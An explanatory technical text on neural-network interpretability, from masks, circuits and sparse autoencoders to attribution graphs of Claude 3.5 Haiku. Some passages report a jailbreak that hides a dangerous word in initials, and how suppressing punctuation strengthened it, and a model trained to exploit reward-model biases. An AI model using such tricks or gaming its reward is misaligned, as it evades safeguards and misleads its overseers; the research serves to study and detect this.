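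For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) covers the steps from setting safety requirements for the learned function, through data and testing, to arguing that the whole system is safe. Under the University of York's AMLAS method (2021), developers likewise start with the safety requirements that the wider system places on a learned component, and support every later step with evidence. In the driving system, the permitted error in distance would then depend on what the planner needs to stop in time, regardless of the average error the perception team has achieved.

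## Can a single trained network be divided into parts that are explained separately?

The checks on the driving system and the taxiing aircraft start from parts that engineers designed. A single trained network has only weights, the adjustable numbers on its connections, and nothing marks where one part ends and another begins. Sun and Guyon note that researchers have no agreed definition of a module, but people commonly expect a module to depend little on the rest of the system, to have its own function, and to be reusable elsewhere. Checking a network part by part requires all three properties to some degree. If a part depends on everything around it, explaining it alone achieves little. If the network solves the same subproblem with different weights in different situations, checking one set of weights doesn't cover the others.

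### Masks and clusters

One way to look for a part is to ask which weights a particular function needs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, answer this by learning a mask:

1. Train the network as usual, then freeze its weights.
2. Choose a function, such as addition in a network that can both add and multiply, and collect examples that need only this function.
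3. Give every weight a number $l_i$ and keep the weight with probability $\sigma(l_i)=1/(1+e^{-l_i})$, which starts at 0.9.
4. Draw a random mask, run the examples through the remaining weights, and adjust the $l_i$ to reduce

$$\text{error on the examples}+\alpha\sum_i l_i$$

5. Repeat this thousands of times, then keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

The second term pushes every weight towards removal, so a weight should remain only if the error would rise without it. If $\alpha$ is too small, the mask keeps useless weights, and if it is too large, the mask drops necessary ones. To choose $\alpha$, Csordás and colleagues first learn a mask for the whole task, raising $\alpha$ until accuracy starts to fall and then lowering it slightly.

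A mask could also create a function instead of finding one the network already had. Other researchers have made untrained networks with random weights do simple tasks only by choosing which weights to keep. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues applied their masks to only about half of each network. In nearly every case the masked half still worked with the unmasked half, so the masks had probably not changed the calculation much.

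Clustering doesn't require anyone to choose a function in advance. It treats each neuron as a point and the size of each weight as the strength of a link, then looks for groups $A_1,\dots,A_k$ with strong links inside and weak links outside. One common measure to minimise is

$$\sum_k\frac{\text{total link strength between }A_k\text{ and the other groups}}{\text{total link strength of all neurons in }A_k}$$

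The calculation is much like the one SpRAy uses to sort heat maps. Other versions group neurons that tend to be active at the same time. Csordás and colleagues object that a neuron is more like a wire than a machine, because two functions can use the same neurons but different weights. Someone also has to work out afterwards what each cluster does.

### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Single neurons are often hard to explain because each one responds to several unrelated things. Suppose two neurons represent three features of an X-ray. A tag changes their activity by $(1,0)$, an opacity by $(-0.5,\,0.87)$ and a pacemaker by $(-0.5,\,-0.87)$. The first neuron responds to all three, so no single name fits it. But if images rarely show more than one of these features, a change near $(1,0)$ almost always means a tag.

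A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds such directions. It rewrites the activity $x$ of one layer as

$$x=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i+\epsilon(x)$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction from a large dictionary, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, $b$ is a constant, and $\epsilon(x)$ is the error left over after adding up the features and the constant. Training reduces the squared error $\lVert\epsilon(x)\rVert^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda\sum_i|f_i(x)|$, and the penalty keeps all but a few features inactive at once. People then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones, so the list of parts depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

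A list of features doesn't show which of them produce a given behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, search for the responsible ones in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each of their dictionaries has 64 times as many features as the layer has numbers. One behaviour they study is choosing a verb that agrees with its subject:

1. Take two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers".
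2. Measure the behaviour with a single number $m$, here the log probability of "are" minus that of "is".
3. Run the model on "The teacher", but give one feature the activity it has for "The teachers". The change in $m$ is that feature's effect.
4. Keep the features with large effects, and do the same for the connections between them.

There are far too many features to swap one at a time, so Marks and colleagues estimate the effects from slopes. If the feature's activity is $a$ for the first input and $a'$ for the second, its effect is roughly

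$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a'-a)$$

One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every feature at once. In the early layers the estimate is too low, so they average the slope over ten steps between the two activities, much as integrated gradients does.

To test a circuit $C$, they set everything outside it to its average activity and compute

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

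Here $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. A circuit that fully reproduces the behaviour scores 1. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of the behaviour, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

Marks and colleagues leave the earliest layers out of this test because they see no reason to expect the features there to carry over. Those features mostly respond to particular words, and the test sentences use words that weren't in the examples used to find the circuit. So even within one grammatical task, part of a circuit is specific to those examples.

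### The effect of each component

Component attribution starts from a single prediction, rather than from a behaviour as mask learning and circuit search do, and estimates how removing each component would change it. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Madry, 2024) introduced a method for this called COAR. It works much like LIME, but removes parts of the model instead of parts of the input. It disables random sets of components, records the output each time, and fits a weighted sum to the results.

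The small X-ray network from earlier has three units, which compute $2t$, $o$ and $t\,o$. For the patient with both a tag and an opacity, they output 2, 1 and 1, and the alarm sounds if the total is at least 2. Let $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ be 1 for a unit we keep and 0 for a unit we disable, and count an alarm as 1 and silence as 0. Fitting a weighted sum to all eight combinations gives

$$0.75\,k_1+0.25\,k_2+0.25\,k_3$$

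This correctly ranks the $2t$ unit as the most important, but it also predicts that disabling this unit alone would lower the output by 0.75, when in fact the alarm still sounds. No weighted sum of single effects can express "the first unit, or else both of the others". The COAR paper shows that its attributions are useful for editing models without further training. An approximation may be good enough for that, but predicting whether the alarm will still sound after a particular change requires knowing exactly how the units combine.

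### Splitting the weights themselves

A sparse autoencoder divides the activity that passes through a network, but the weights do the calculating. According to Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, this mismatch makes it hard to predict how a model will perform on data from a different distribution. They divide the weights instead. A weight matrix $W$ becomes a sum of simple pieces,

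$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the remainder. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later paper on the same approach, describes what each piece does to an input $x$. It measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in $x$ and adds a corresponding amount of the direction $u_c$ to the output. Another number, $g_c(x)$, records whether the piece matters for this input:

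$$\text{contribution of piece }c=g_c(x)\,(v_c^{\top}x)\,u_c$$

A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so the pieces have to meet further conditions. They must be simple, and each input should need as few of them as possible. Disabling any combination of the pieces that an input doesn't need must leave the output unchanged. Without that last condition, a method could add a useless piece $P$ and its opposite $-P$. Disabling both changes nothing, but disabling only one would damage the output.

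In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) tested random combinations of disabled pieces in toy models whose true mechanisms they knew. Random tests can easily miss a harmful combination. If the output fails only when 20 particular pieces are all disabled, and each test disables each piece independently with probability one half, the chance of finding the failure in one test is about one in a million. The 2026 method therefore searches for the most damaging combination during training. Bushnaq and colleagues used it to divide a complete but small language model with four layers and 67 million weights.

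### Do trained networks have separate parts?

Csordás and colleagues first trained a network to add or multiply two numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. With only the weights in the addition mask, the network got 100% of additions and 0% of multiplications right, and tended to add when asked to multiply. Without those weights, it got 13% of additions and 69% of multiplications right, so it had specialised to some extent. But multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, and removing the multiplication weights left only 20% accuracy on addition, so the two operations also shared weights that addition needed.

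In the next experiment, the network received four numbers and had to output $a+b$ and $c+d$ in separate places. A programmer would write one addition routine and use it for both sums. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary layered network on this task, for which guessing would score 1%.

| Weights kept | $a+b$ | $c+d$ |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those for $a+b$ | 100% | 1% |
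| All except those for $a+b$ | 20% | 94% |
| Only those for $c+d$ | 1% | 100% |
| All except those for $c+d$ | 92% | 21% |

The network had learned addition twice, using almost entirely different weights for $a+b$ and $c+d$. To check that their method could detect shared weights, Csordás and colleagues copied the input and output weights of one pair to the other, which made the two pairs indistinguishable in the layers between. The method then found almost complete sharing in those layers. In the unaltered network, an engineer who had verified the part that computes $a+b$ would know nothing about how the network computes $c+d$.

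They connect this to neural networks' well-known tendency to fail on new combinations of familiar pieces. Their example is SCAN, a dataset in which a network has to translate commands such as "jump twice" into outputs such as "JUMP JUMP". They trained networks on every kind of command, including "jump twice", and then learned a mask on a restricted set that contained "jump" only on its own but other verbs in all combinations. If the network had one rule for "jump" and one for "twice", the restricted commands would require both, and the mask would keep them. Instead, the reduced network did much worse on combinations with "jump". In one type of network, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights that produce "JUMP". Performance dropped similarly when they learned masks on easy mathematics questions and tested them on hard ones that follow the same rules.

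Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks recognise patterns of words and don't apply reusable rules. This may be slightly too strong, because a mask removes every weight it can. If a network had both a general rule and a way of handling "jump" alone that used fewer weights, the mask would keep only the second. In either case, the weights that handled the familiar commands were not enough for the new combinations.

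Image classifiers also had specialised parts. Csordás and colleagues removed the weights needed for only one class of photograph, and accuracy on that class fell by 40 to 60% in a small network and by almost 100% in a much deeper one. Without its airplane weights, the network often misclassified airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. This suggests that the network uses the background as a shortcut, which someone could test by changing the sky in the photographs.

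### Parts for "inside" and "touching"

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, looked for parts of a network that solve the separate steps of one task. The network had to pick the odd one out of four pictures. In three, one shape was inside another and touched it, while the fourth broke this rule. The network could store the whole arrangement as a single template, or it could check "inside" and "touching" separately and combine the answers.

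To find out, Lepori and colleagues learned a mask for "inside" and tested it on two sets of puzzles. In one set the odd picture broke only the "inside" condition, and in the other it broke only the "touching" condition. If the network had separate parts, the "inside" part should do better on the first set than on the second, and the network without that part should do better on the second. If the network used a single template, both should do equally well on the two sets. They ran the same test for the number of shapes and, in a small version of the language model BERT, for sentences in which two words had to agree in number. Nearly all the networks had reached above 99% accuracy on their full task.

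In all 16 combinations of network, task and subtask they tried, the part did significantly better on its own subtask than on the other, but removing it had a significantly different effect on the two subtasks in only 8. One image network handled "touching" in a small separate part but seemed to spread the counting of shapes across many weights. For three of the six subtasks in that type of network, the results didn't differ significantly from those for a network with random weights.

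The results may also slightly overstate how cleanly the networks divide into parts, because for each part Lepori and colleagues tried up to 24 search settings and kept the one that gave the clearest separation on a validation set. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from general data, made the parts in the language models more consistent but had no clear benefit for images.

The two papers seem to disagree because they tested different things. The network that learned addition twice, with a clean part for $a+b$ and another for $c+d$, would pass a test for separate parts but fail a test for reuse. Lepori and colleagues add that Csordás and colleagues never looked for a part that carries out "repeat" in general. Lepori and colleagues did not test whether the parts they found keep working in new combinations, and they leave the link with generalisation to future work.

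A separate part can still contain a shortcut. In the sentences used with BERT, the subject was always the second word, as in "the farmer near the parent is old". A part that appears to find out whether the subject is singular could be checking only the second word, and would then go wrong on "yesterday the farmer was old". Lepori and colleagues acknowledge this and say it doesn't affect their question, which is how the network arranges its parts. But it is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the label "subject" to predict what the network will do with other sentences.

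The newest evidence comes from dividing the weights of the 67-million-weight language model. Bushnaq and colleagues report that many of the pieces are easy to interpret. For example, two of them together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is", which helps the model distinguish between uses of these words. The pieces in the attention layers usually extend across several attention heads, so a researcher who explains one head at a time would split them up.

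Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions, and the edit had the intended effect. This is better evidence than a plausible label because it tests a prediction about the model. They are cautious about the larger claim, noting that it requires first accepting that networks beyond toy models have true mechanisms at all.

### A profession classifier that relied on gender

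Marks and colleagues give the fullest example of dividing a network to improve its generalisation. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell from short biographies whether a person was a professor or a nurse. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could use either profession or gender, as in Lee and colleagues' imagined text about doctors.

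The repair, called SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Find the features that affect the classifier's answers on the training data, using the circuit search described above.
2. Have a person look at each feature and judge whether it has anything to do with the profession.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the classifier runs.
4. If desired, train the final layer again on the same biased data, with those features still at zero.

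Marks and colleagues then measured accuracy on balanced data, which included male nurses and female professors. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, counting "professor" as "man" and "nurse" as "woman". A score of 50% means the answers had no connection to gender. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
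|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Predicts from a list of named concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Neurons removed with the help of balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Features removed with the help of balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Features removed by human judgement (SHIFT) | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

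The original classifier was much better at detecting gender than profession. After people removed the irrelevant features and retrained the last layer, it was about as accurate as a classifier trained on balanced data, although its own training data contained no male nurses or female professors. Human judgement also did at least as well as an automatic search that used balanced data to choose features. The choice of parts matters a lot, because removing neurons instead of features left the classifier strongly dependent on gender, even when the neurons were chosen using balanced data.

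Here, an explanation of known data led to a correct prediction about people outside that data. Marks and colleagues argue that the method works even if nobody knows the unintended cue in advance. The experiment only partly supports this, because they created the bias themselves and most people would recognise gender as an irrelevant cue. Gender is also explicit in words such as "she". A feature that responds to the style of one hospital's reports would be harder to label, and the person judging it might not know whether the style is related to the disease.

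*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the test with a faster way of finding the features. It fits a simple linear classifier that uses few features and ranks them by their weights. This took less computing time than SHIFT and required removing fewer features, but people still had to judge which features were linked to gender.

### Joining the explanations

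Once each part has an explanation, somebody has to combine them. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) give rules for doing this with relevance propagation. Within each part, relevance divides the responsibility for the part's output among its inputs, in shares that add up to 1. If one part feeds another, we multiply the shares along each route and add up the routes:

$$R(i\mid\text{output})=\sum_j R_1(i\mid j)\,R_2(j\mid\text{output})$$

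$R_2$ is the share that the later part attributes to the intermediate value $j$, and $R_1$ is the share of $j$ that the earlier part attributes to the input $i$. For parts that run in parallel, we add the contributions.

Suppose value $p$ accounts for 70% of the later part's decision and value $q$ for 30%. In the earlier part, the tag accounts for 90% of $p$ and 20% of $q$, and the opacity accounts for the rest. The tag's share of the whole decision is then $0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.2=0.69$, and the opacity's is 0.31. The shares behave like probabilities, except that some can be negative.

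Xiong and colleagues tested this on a network that predicts who has caught a disease. In their simulation, 500 people met in pairs, and an infected person could pass on the disease. One part of the network updated a memory of each person after every meeting, and later parts turned the memories into predictions. They checked whether the meetings an explanation identified as most relevant included a complete chain of infection from an original case to the person in question. The explanation that joined all the parts scored 0.844 on average, where 1 means the chain was always included. An explanation of the later parts alone scored 0.104, because it left out how the memories had formed.

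Scoring meetings individually sometimes failed to reveal the true chain. In one case, a meeting in the true chain received negative relevance, but when Xiong and colleagues scored sets of three meetings together, the true chain came first. Joint scores include some of the interactions that individual scores miss, but the number of possible sets grows quickly. For example, 1,000 meetings form about 166 million sets of three.

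The rules guarantee that the shares add up, but not that they are correct. As the two versions of the tag network showed, networks with the same outputs can assign relevance differently if they are wired differently. The shares also apply to only one decision, so $p$ might get 70% for this patient and 5% for the next. Finally, this network's designers had named its parts. If researchers had to find the parts inside a network themselves, a mistake about where a part ends would affect every product.

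Splitting the weights also allows explanations to be combined across inputs instead of across layers. Suppose one sentence needs pieces 1 and 2, and another needs only piece 3. If any combination of unneeded pieces can be disabled without changing the output, then keeping pieces 1, 2 and 3 reproduces the output for both sentences. Bushnaq and colleagues regard this as an important advantage of their method. A circuit tested only by disabling everything else at once has no such guarantee, because adding parts from a second circuit might change the first one's output. The guarantee still depends on the inputs used in training, because a new kind of sentence may need a piece that none of the training sentences did.

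### Backup parts

The infection study compared relevance with occlusion, which hides one input at a time and records the change in the output. In another of its simulations, a neural network had to detect whether a social network contained a group of attackers. When there were two such groups, occlusion often missed both, because hiding either one left the correct answer unchanged.

The same thing can happen with parts inside a network. In the network that added twice, Csordás and colleagues removed the weights for $a+b$ from the middle layers but left the first and last layers whole. Accuracy on $a+b$ stayed at around 90%. When they also restricted the first and last layers to the weights that the full task needed, accuracy fell to 7% in the ordinary layered network. The network seemed to contain several subnetworks that could each do the addition, including some that it did not normally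 need, though Csordás and colleagues could not explain why.

Disabling one part at a time can therefore give misleading results, as it did with the units of the X-ray network. A backup may also fail on unseen data, as Li and colleagues suspected in the bracket networks.

Splitting the weights doesn't fully solve this problem. If either of two pieces is enough to produce an output, the shortest description lists only one of them as necessary. That description is correct for that input but omits the piece that takes over when the listed one fails. Some functions have no backup, though. In the verb experiment, Marks and colleagues destroyed the model's ability to choose the right verb by disabling only a few features.

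### The unexplained remainder

The features in Pythia-70M left between 1% and 15% of the variance in its activity unexplained. Marks and colleagues include this remainder, $\epsilon(x)$, as a separate part of their circuits, so that the parts sum to the model's activity, but what the remainder does is still unexplained. When they removed it from the model's main channel between layers, performance dropped severely. Simplifying a circuit enough for a person to read loses even more. Their best-documented circuit, for sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like does", has 86 parts and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

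Something that accounts for little of the variance can still matter a lot on new data, as the number $b$ did in the earlier alarm example. Training pushes a sparse autoencoder to leave out features that are rare in its training data, because omitting them adds little to its average error.

*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) tries to recover such features by training autoencoders that each specialise in one subject area. Replacing the general autoencoder with a specialised one in the profession test raised accuracy from 88.5% to 90.2% and accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 88.5%. The new features captured some of what the general autoencoder had left in the remainder, so the remainder had probably contained some of the information about gender or profession.

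The size of the gain is hard to judge. The figures for the general autoencoder match those that Marks and colleagues obtained with human judgement, whereas the figures for the specialised one come from an automatic search that used balanced data. Marks and colleagues got only 62.9% on the worst group with a search of that kind, so a like-for-like comparison could show a larger improvement than the paper reports. But the search needs biographies of male nurses and female professors, and SHIFT was designed to work without them.

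## How far do these checks reach in large language models?

The language models that Marks, Bushnaq and their colleagues took apart have only about 70 million weights. Commercial chatbots are far larger and do thousands of tasks instead of one. Much of the detailed work on their internals concerns Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku is much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, so a method that works on it may not work on them.

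### What changes with size

The pneumonia classifier's new data were easy to identify because they were X-rays from hospitals that had supplied no training images. New data are harder to define for large language models, which learn from text of almost every kind, including source code, chat logs and court rulings. Nearly every long prompt is a new string of words, but its subject is nearly always familiar. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{47}$ strings of ten words, far more than people have ever written.

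Suppose a model correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". If it first identifies the state and then that state's capital, it should also answer correctly for a small Texan town that the training text seldom mentions, but it may fail if it has memorised a similar sentence. Nobody can tell whether the small town is a new kind of input for the model without knowing how the model works.

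The outputs are open-ended too. A classifier gives one label, but a language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a 300-token answer involves 300 predictions. Researchers usually explain just one of them. For example, to study why Claude refuses a request, they explain why it produces the word "I", because its refusals usually begin with "I apologize". This approach doesn't work for a bias that appears only over a whole essay, because no single word shows it.

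There is also no agreed list of correct cues. Gender was irrelevant to the profession classifier, so people could remove it, but a general model needs gender to choose between "he" and "she". Lee and colleagues give the example of translating "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which has to mark the doctor as male or female although the English sentence does not specify the doctor's gender. The masculine form is a valid translation, and the model might choose it because it is the default in Spanish or because the model associates doctors with men. Finding that the model uses a gender feature therefore does not by itself reveal a fault.

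Finally, there are too many parts to read. One dictionary for Haiku has 30 million features. At a minute per feature, someone working eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need 250 years to look at them all, and that leaves out the connections between them.

### Tracing one answer

Researchers therefore often explain a single prompt at a time. An attribution graph shows which features contributed to one output token and how they affected each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one as follows:

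1. Train a stand-in for the model's MLP layers, which process each token position separately. The stand-in, called a transcoder, reproduces their output using a few active features. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point, whereas a transcoder imitates a calculation.)
2. Run the model on a prompt, keep its attention patterns fixed, and add the stand-in's errors as separate terms. The total now matches the model's output exactly for this prompt.
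3. Calculate how much each active feature $s$ contributes to each later feature $t$.
4. Remove the features and connections that have little influence on the output.
5. Group features with related meanings and name the groups.
6. Suppress or swap a group in the original model and see whether the output changes as the graph implies.

The contribution in step 3 is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of $s$ and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to $t$ for this prompt. If a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 2 and a connection of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, it contributes 3. All the contributions to "Texas" add up to its activity, apart from a threshold below which the feature stays silent.

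Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied this to the Dallas prompt in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The graph contained a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin". When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Haiku therefore takes the two steps, alongside a more direct route. The swap also shows that the step from state to capital works for another state, which is some evidence that it would work for an unfamiliar town. Swaps involving places that aren't American states sometimes needed a stronger intervention, so the step may be less reliable for those places.

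Another graph led to a correct forecast about a new input, even though its explanation was incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues studied a trick prompt that hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. Haiku started to give a forbidden answer but began to refuse once it had finished its first sentence. The graph linked the refusal to features that respond to the start of a new sentence, which suggested that a request to avoid punctuation would delay it. Adding that request did make the trick somewhat more effective. However, further experiments suggested that the most important part of the mechanism lay in the attention patterns, which the graph holds fixed and does not explain.

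### How Haiku counts characters

Emails and old documents often break their lines at a fixed width. To continue such a text, a model has to predict where each line ends, although it receives only a sequence of numbers that stand for tokens. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out how Haiku does this. In their main example, a line holds at most 50 characters, and the current line has 42 and ends in "also called". "Tin" would fit, because with the space it brings the line to 46. "Aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before that word.

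The calculation has four parts:

1. **Count the current line.** Ten features each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. Together they indicate roughly how long the line is.
2. **Measure the earlier lines.** Other features, active at each line break, record the length of the line that has just ended.
3. **Estimate the space left.** Some attention heads attend to the previous line break when the current count is slightly below the line width.
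4. **Compare this space with the likely next word.** If the word is too long, the model predicts a line break.

In the attention formula used earlier for the bracket networks, the product of the query for count $i$ and the key for width $w$ is largest when $w=i+\varepsilon$. The offset $\varepsilon$ differs between heads. One head gives similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain, but other heads distinguish the two cases. This rule does not depend on a particular width, so it should also work for untested widths. In texts wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

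Gurnee and colleagues confirmed the first part by replacing the activity that encodes a count of 42 characters with the average activity for other counts, which changed where Haiku broke the line. Removing the count made Haiku's predictions much worse only when the next token was a line break.

Then they looked for the "visual illusion" mentioned earlier. Across a wider range of text, they found that some of the counting heads attend to "@@" instead of the previous line break. Programmers' lists of code changes use "@@" as a marker, and it can make sense to start counting from there. If the account was right, inserting "@@" into ordinary prose should upset the count even if the line stayed the same length. The insertion did disrupt the prediction of a line break.

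To see whether any odd insertion would do this, they tried 180 pairs of characters. The probability of a line break was originally 0.79. Most pairs lowered it moderately but left a line break as the top prediction. A few pairs, mostly symbols used in code, disrupted the prediction substantially, and many of these also drew attention away from the previous line break.

A test set of ordinary prose would probably not have included any of these inputs, so the explanation revealed a failure that a test score would not have shown. But the researchers had to run the model on code to notice how it responds to "@@", and they found the other harmful pairs by trying many pairs. The task also suits the method because Haiku does it well and a program can produce endless examples with known answers. Producing such examples would be much harder for a quality such as tact.

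Even for this task, describing everything in terms of features made the explanation needlessly complicated, a problem Gurnee and colleagues call a complexity tax. The ten counting features lie along one smooth curve, and treating each count as a position on that curve made the comparison in the third part much easier to understand. Gurnee and colleagues found the curve by hand and call for methods that could find such structures automatically.

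### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. The stand-in is also imperfect. For a smaller 18-layer model, the best stand-in without error terms predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. These prompts were deliberately difficult, limited to cases where the original predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence.

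A graph shows only active features, so it can't directly show why something did not happen. When Haiku wrote the dangerous word and carried on, the graph did not show why the refusal features stayed almost inactive. Heat maps had the same limitation with a missing watermark.

For these reasons, a search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one model in ten contains a dangerous hidden calculation, and a search finds it in a quarter of those models and never raises false alarms. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to only 7.7%. A search that found 90% of such calculations would lower it to 1.1%. Nobody knows the real detection rate, and the developers' figure of a quarter does not measure it. The developers say that finding no problem should change one's opinion very modestly.

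Better software has reduced some of the labour. After pruning, a graph often still has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, and people used to group the features by hand. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to group them instead. On prompts like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. They also annotated 1,000 graphs for completions of Wikipedia text and used another model to pick out the interesting ones. The result on the Dallas-style prompts is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often the software would find a step that nobody expects, because anyone can say in advance what the intermediate step for Dallas should be.

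The dictionary may not always be worth using either. Marks and colleagues needed far fewer features than neurons to account for a grammatical behaviour. However, *ADAG* (2026), which describes another tool for labelling graphs, cites a newer result in which circuits of ordinary MLP neurons were about as small as circuits of sparse features.

Showing that a mechanism is general also requires comparing the graphs of individual prompts. Lindsey and colleagues look for features and connections that recur across prompts, but they warn that this gives only a lower limit on generality, because two features with different labels may belong to the same mechanism. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* swaps one place for another in prompts about capitals, and its results suggest that early and late layers differ in what carries over between prompts.

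### Sparse features on unfamiliar data

A dictionary of features can itself fail to generalise. Researchers had found a direction in chatbots' activity that strongly affects whether they refuse a request. A good sparse autoencoder should be able to rebuild this direction $r$ from a small set $S$ of its own feature directions:

$$r\approx\sum_{i\in S}c_i v_i$$

In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane and colleagues tested this on Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chatbot. An autoencoder trained on the chatbot's activity while it processed web text could not rebuild the direction from a few understandable features. Its closest feature was too coarse and changed the chatbot's behaviour less effectively than the direction did. An autoencoder trained on chat data did better. Lee and colleagues describe this finding the other way round, as a feature from chat data that failed on web text.

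One likely reason is that sparse autoencoders tend to leave out features that are rare in their training data. A refusal feature might appear in one web token in 100,000 but one chat token in 50, so leaving it out would add 2,000 times as much to the average error on chat as on web text. Lindsey and colleagues similarly found very few refusal features in their own dictionaries when they trained them only on general text.

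Features from general text can still work in conversations. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had secretly trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training. Their transcoder had never been trained on conversations, but it had a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short conversations they tried. When they removed the conversational format, the feature was active in only one. The model also had an odd habit of adding an unrequested verse about the poem itself when it wrote poetry. Suppressing this feature and related ones reduced the chance of this from about 48% to 12%. Lindsey and colleagues knew which biases to look for, so this was easier than discovering an unknown goal.

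Another test of sparse features is whether they help to detect a known concept in new data. A linear probe estimates the probability of the concept from the model's raw activity $x$, while a sparse probe uses only a few feature activities $f_i(x)$:

$$p_{\text{linear}}=\sigma(w\cdot x+b),\qquad p_{\text{sparse}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i\in S}w_i f_i(x)+b\Big)$$

One might expect the sparse probe to generalise better, because a feature that truly represents harmful intent should mean the same thing everywhere. A linear probe can pick up any quirk of its training examples, as the probe for mistakes about prices apparently did before the currency sign changed.

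In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether features from sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts from outside the training distribution. The features did worse than linear probes, which needed little compute and performed very well. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

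*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Sparse features at first seemed good at identifying spurious correlations, but simple methods without an autoencoder then achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that apparent advantages repeatedly disappeared once the researchers looked hard for a strong alternative. They had hoped for the opposite result. Their paper also notes that earlier successes, including the repair of the profession classifier, each involved a single example, and that the comparisons with alternatives varied in rigour.

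Both studies mostly concern concepts that somebody has already named and labelled, which is where linear probes work best. Nobody can train a probe for a cue they don't suspect. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the line breaks using only probes and swaps, and made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for by examining sparse features. Sparse features therefore seem more useful for suggesting a cue than for measuring one, and a simple probe can often do the measuring once the cue has been named.

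However, the suggestions can vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. One dictionary may lack a feature for a hospital's writing style while another dictionary for the same model has one, so a missing feature is weak evidence that the model ignores the style. A feature that appears in only one dictionary may still be useful if suppressing it changes the model's output as predicted.

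Training on the right kind of data largely repaired the missing refusal feature. But an engineer worried about unforeseen inputs doesn't know which kind of data that is.

### Descriptions in plain English

A newer method replaces the dictionary with ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and others at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in 2026. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) explain in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, the method uses two adapted copies of the model:

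1. Record the model's activity $h$ at one layer, about two thirds of the way through.
2. Give $h$ to the first copy, which writes a short description of it.
3. Give only the description to the other copy, which tries to turn it back into the original activity. Call the result $\hat h$.
4. Adjust both copies to reduce the squared difference between $h$ and $\hat h$.

The score is the fraction of variance explained,

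$$1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activity. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect recovery scores 1. Three Claude models scored about 0.6 to 0.8.

Step 4 does not require the description to be readable, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't read. To discourage this, the developers first train the copies on summaries that Claude wrote of the text before each activity. They then penalise the describing copy if its style drifts too far.

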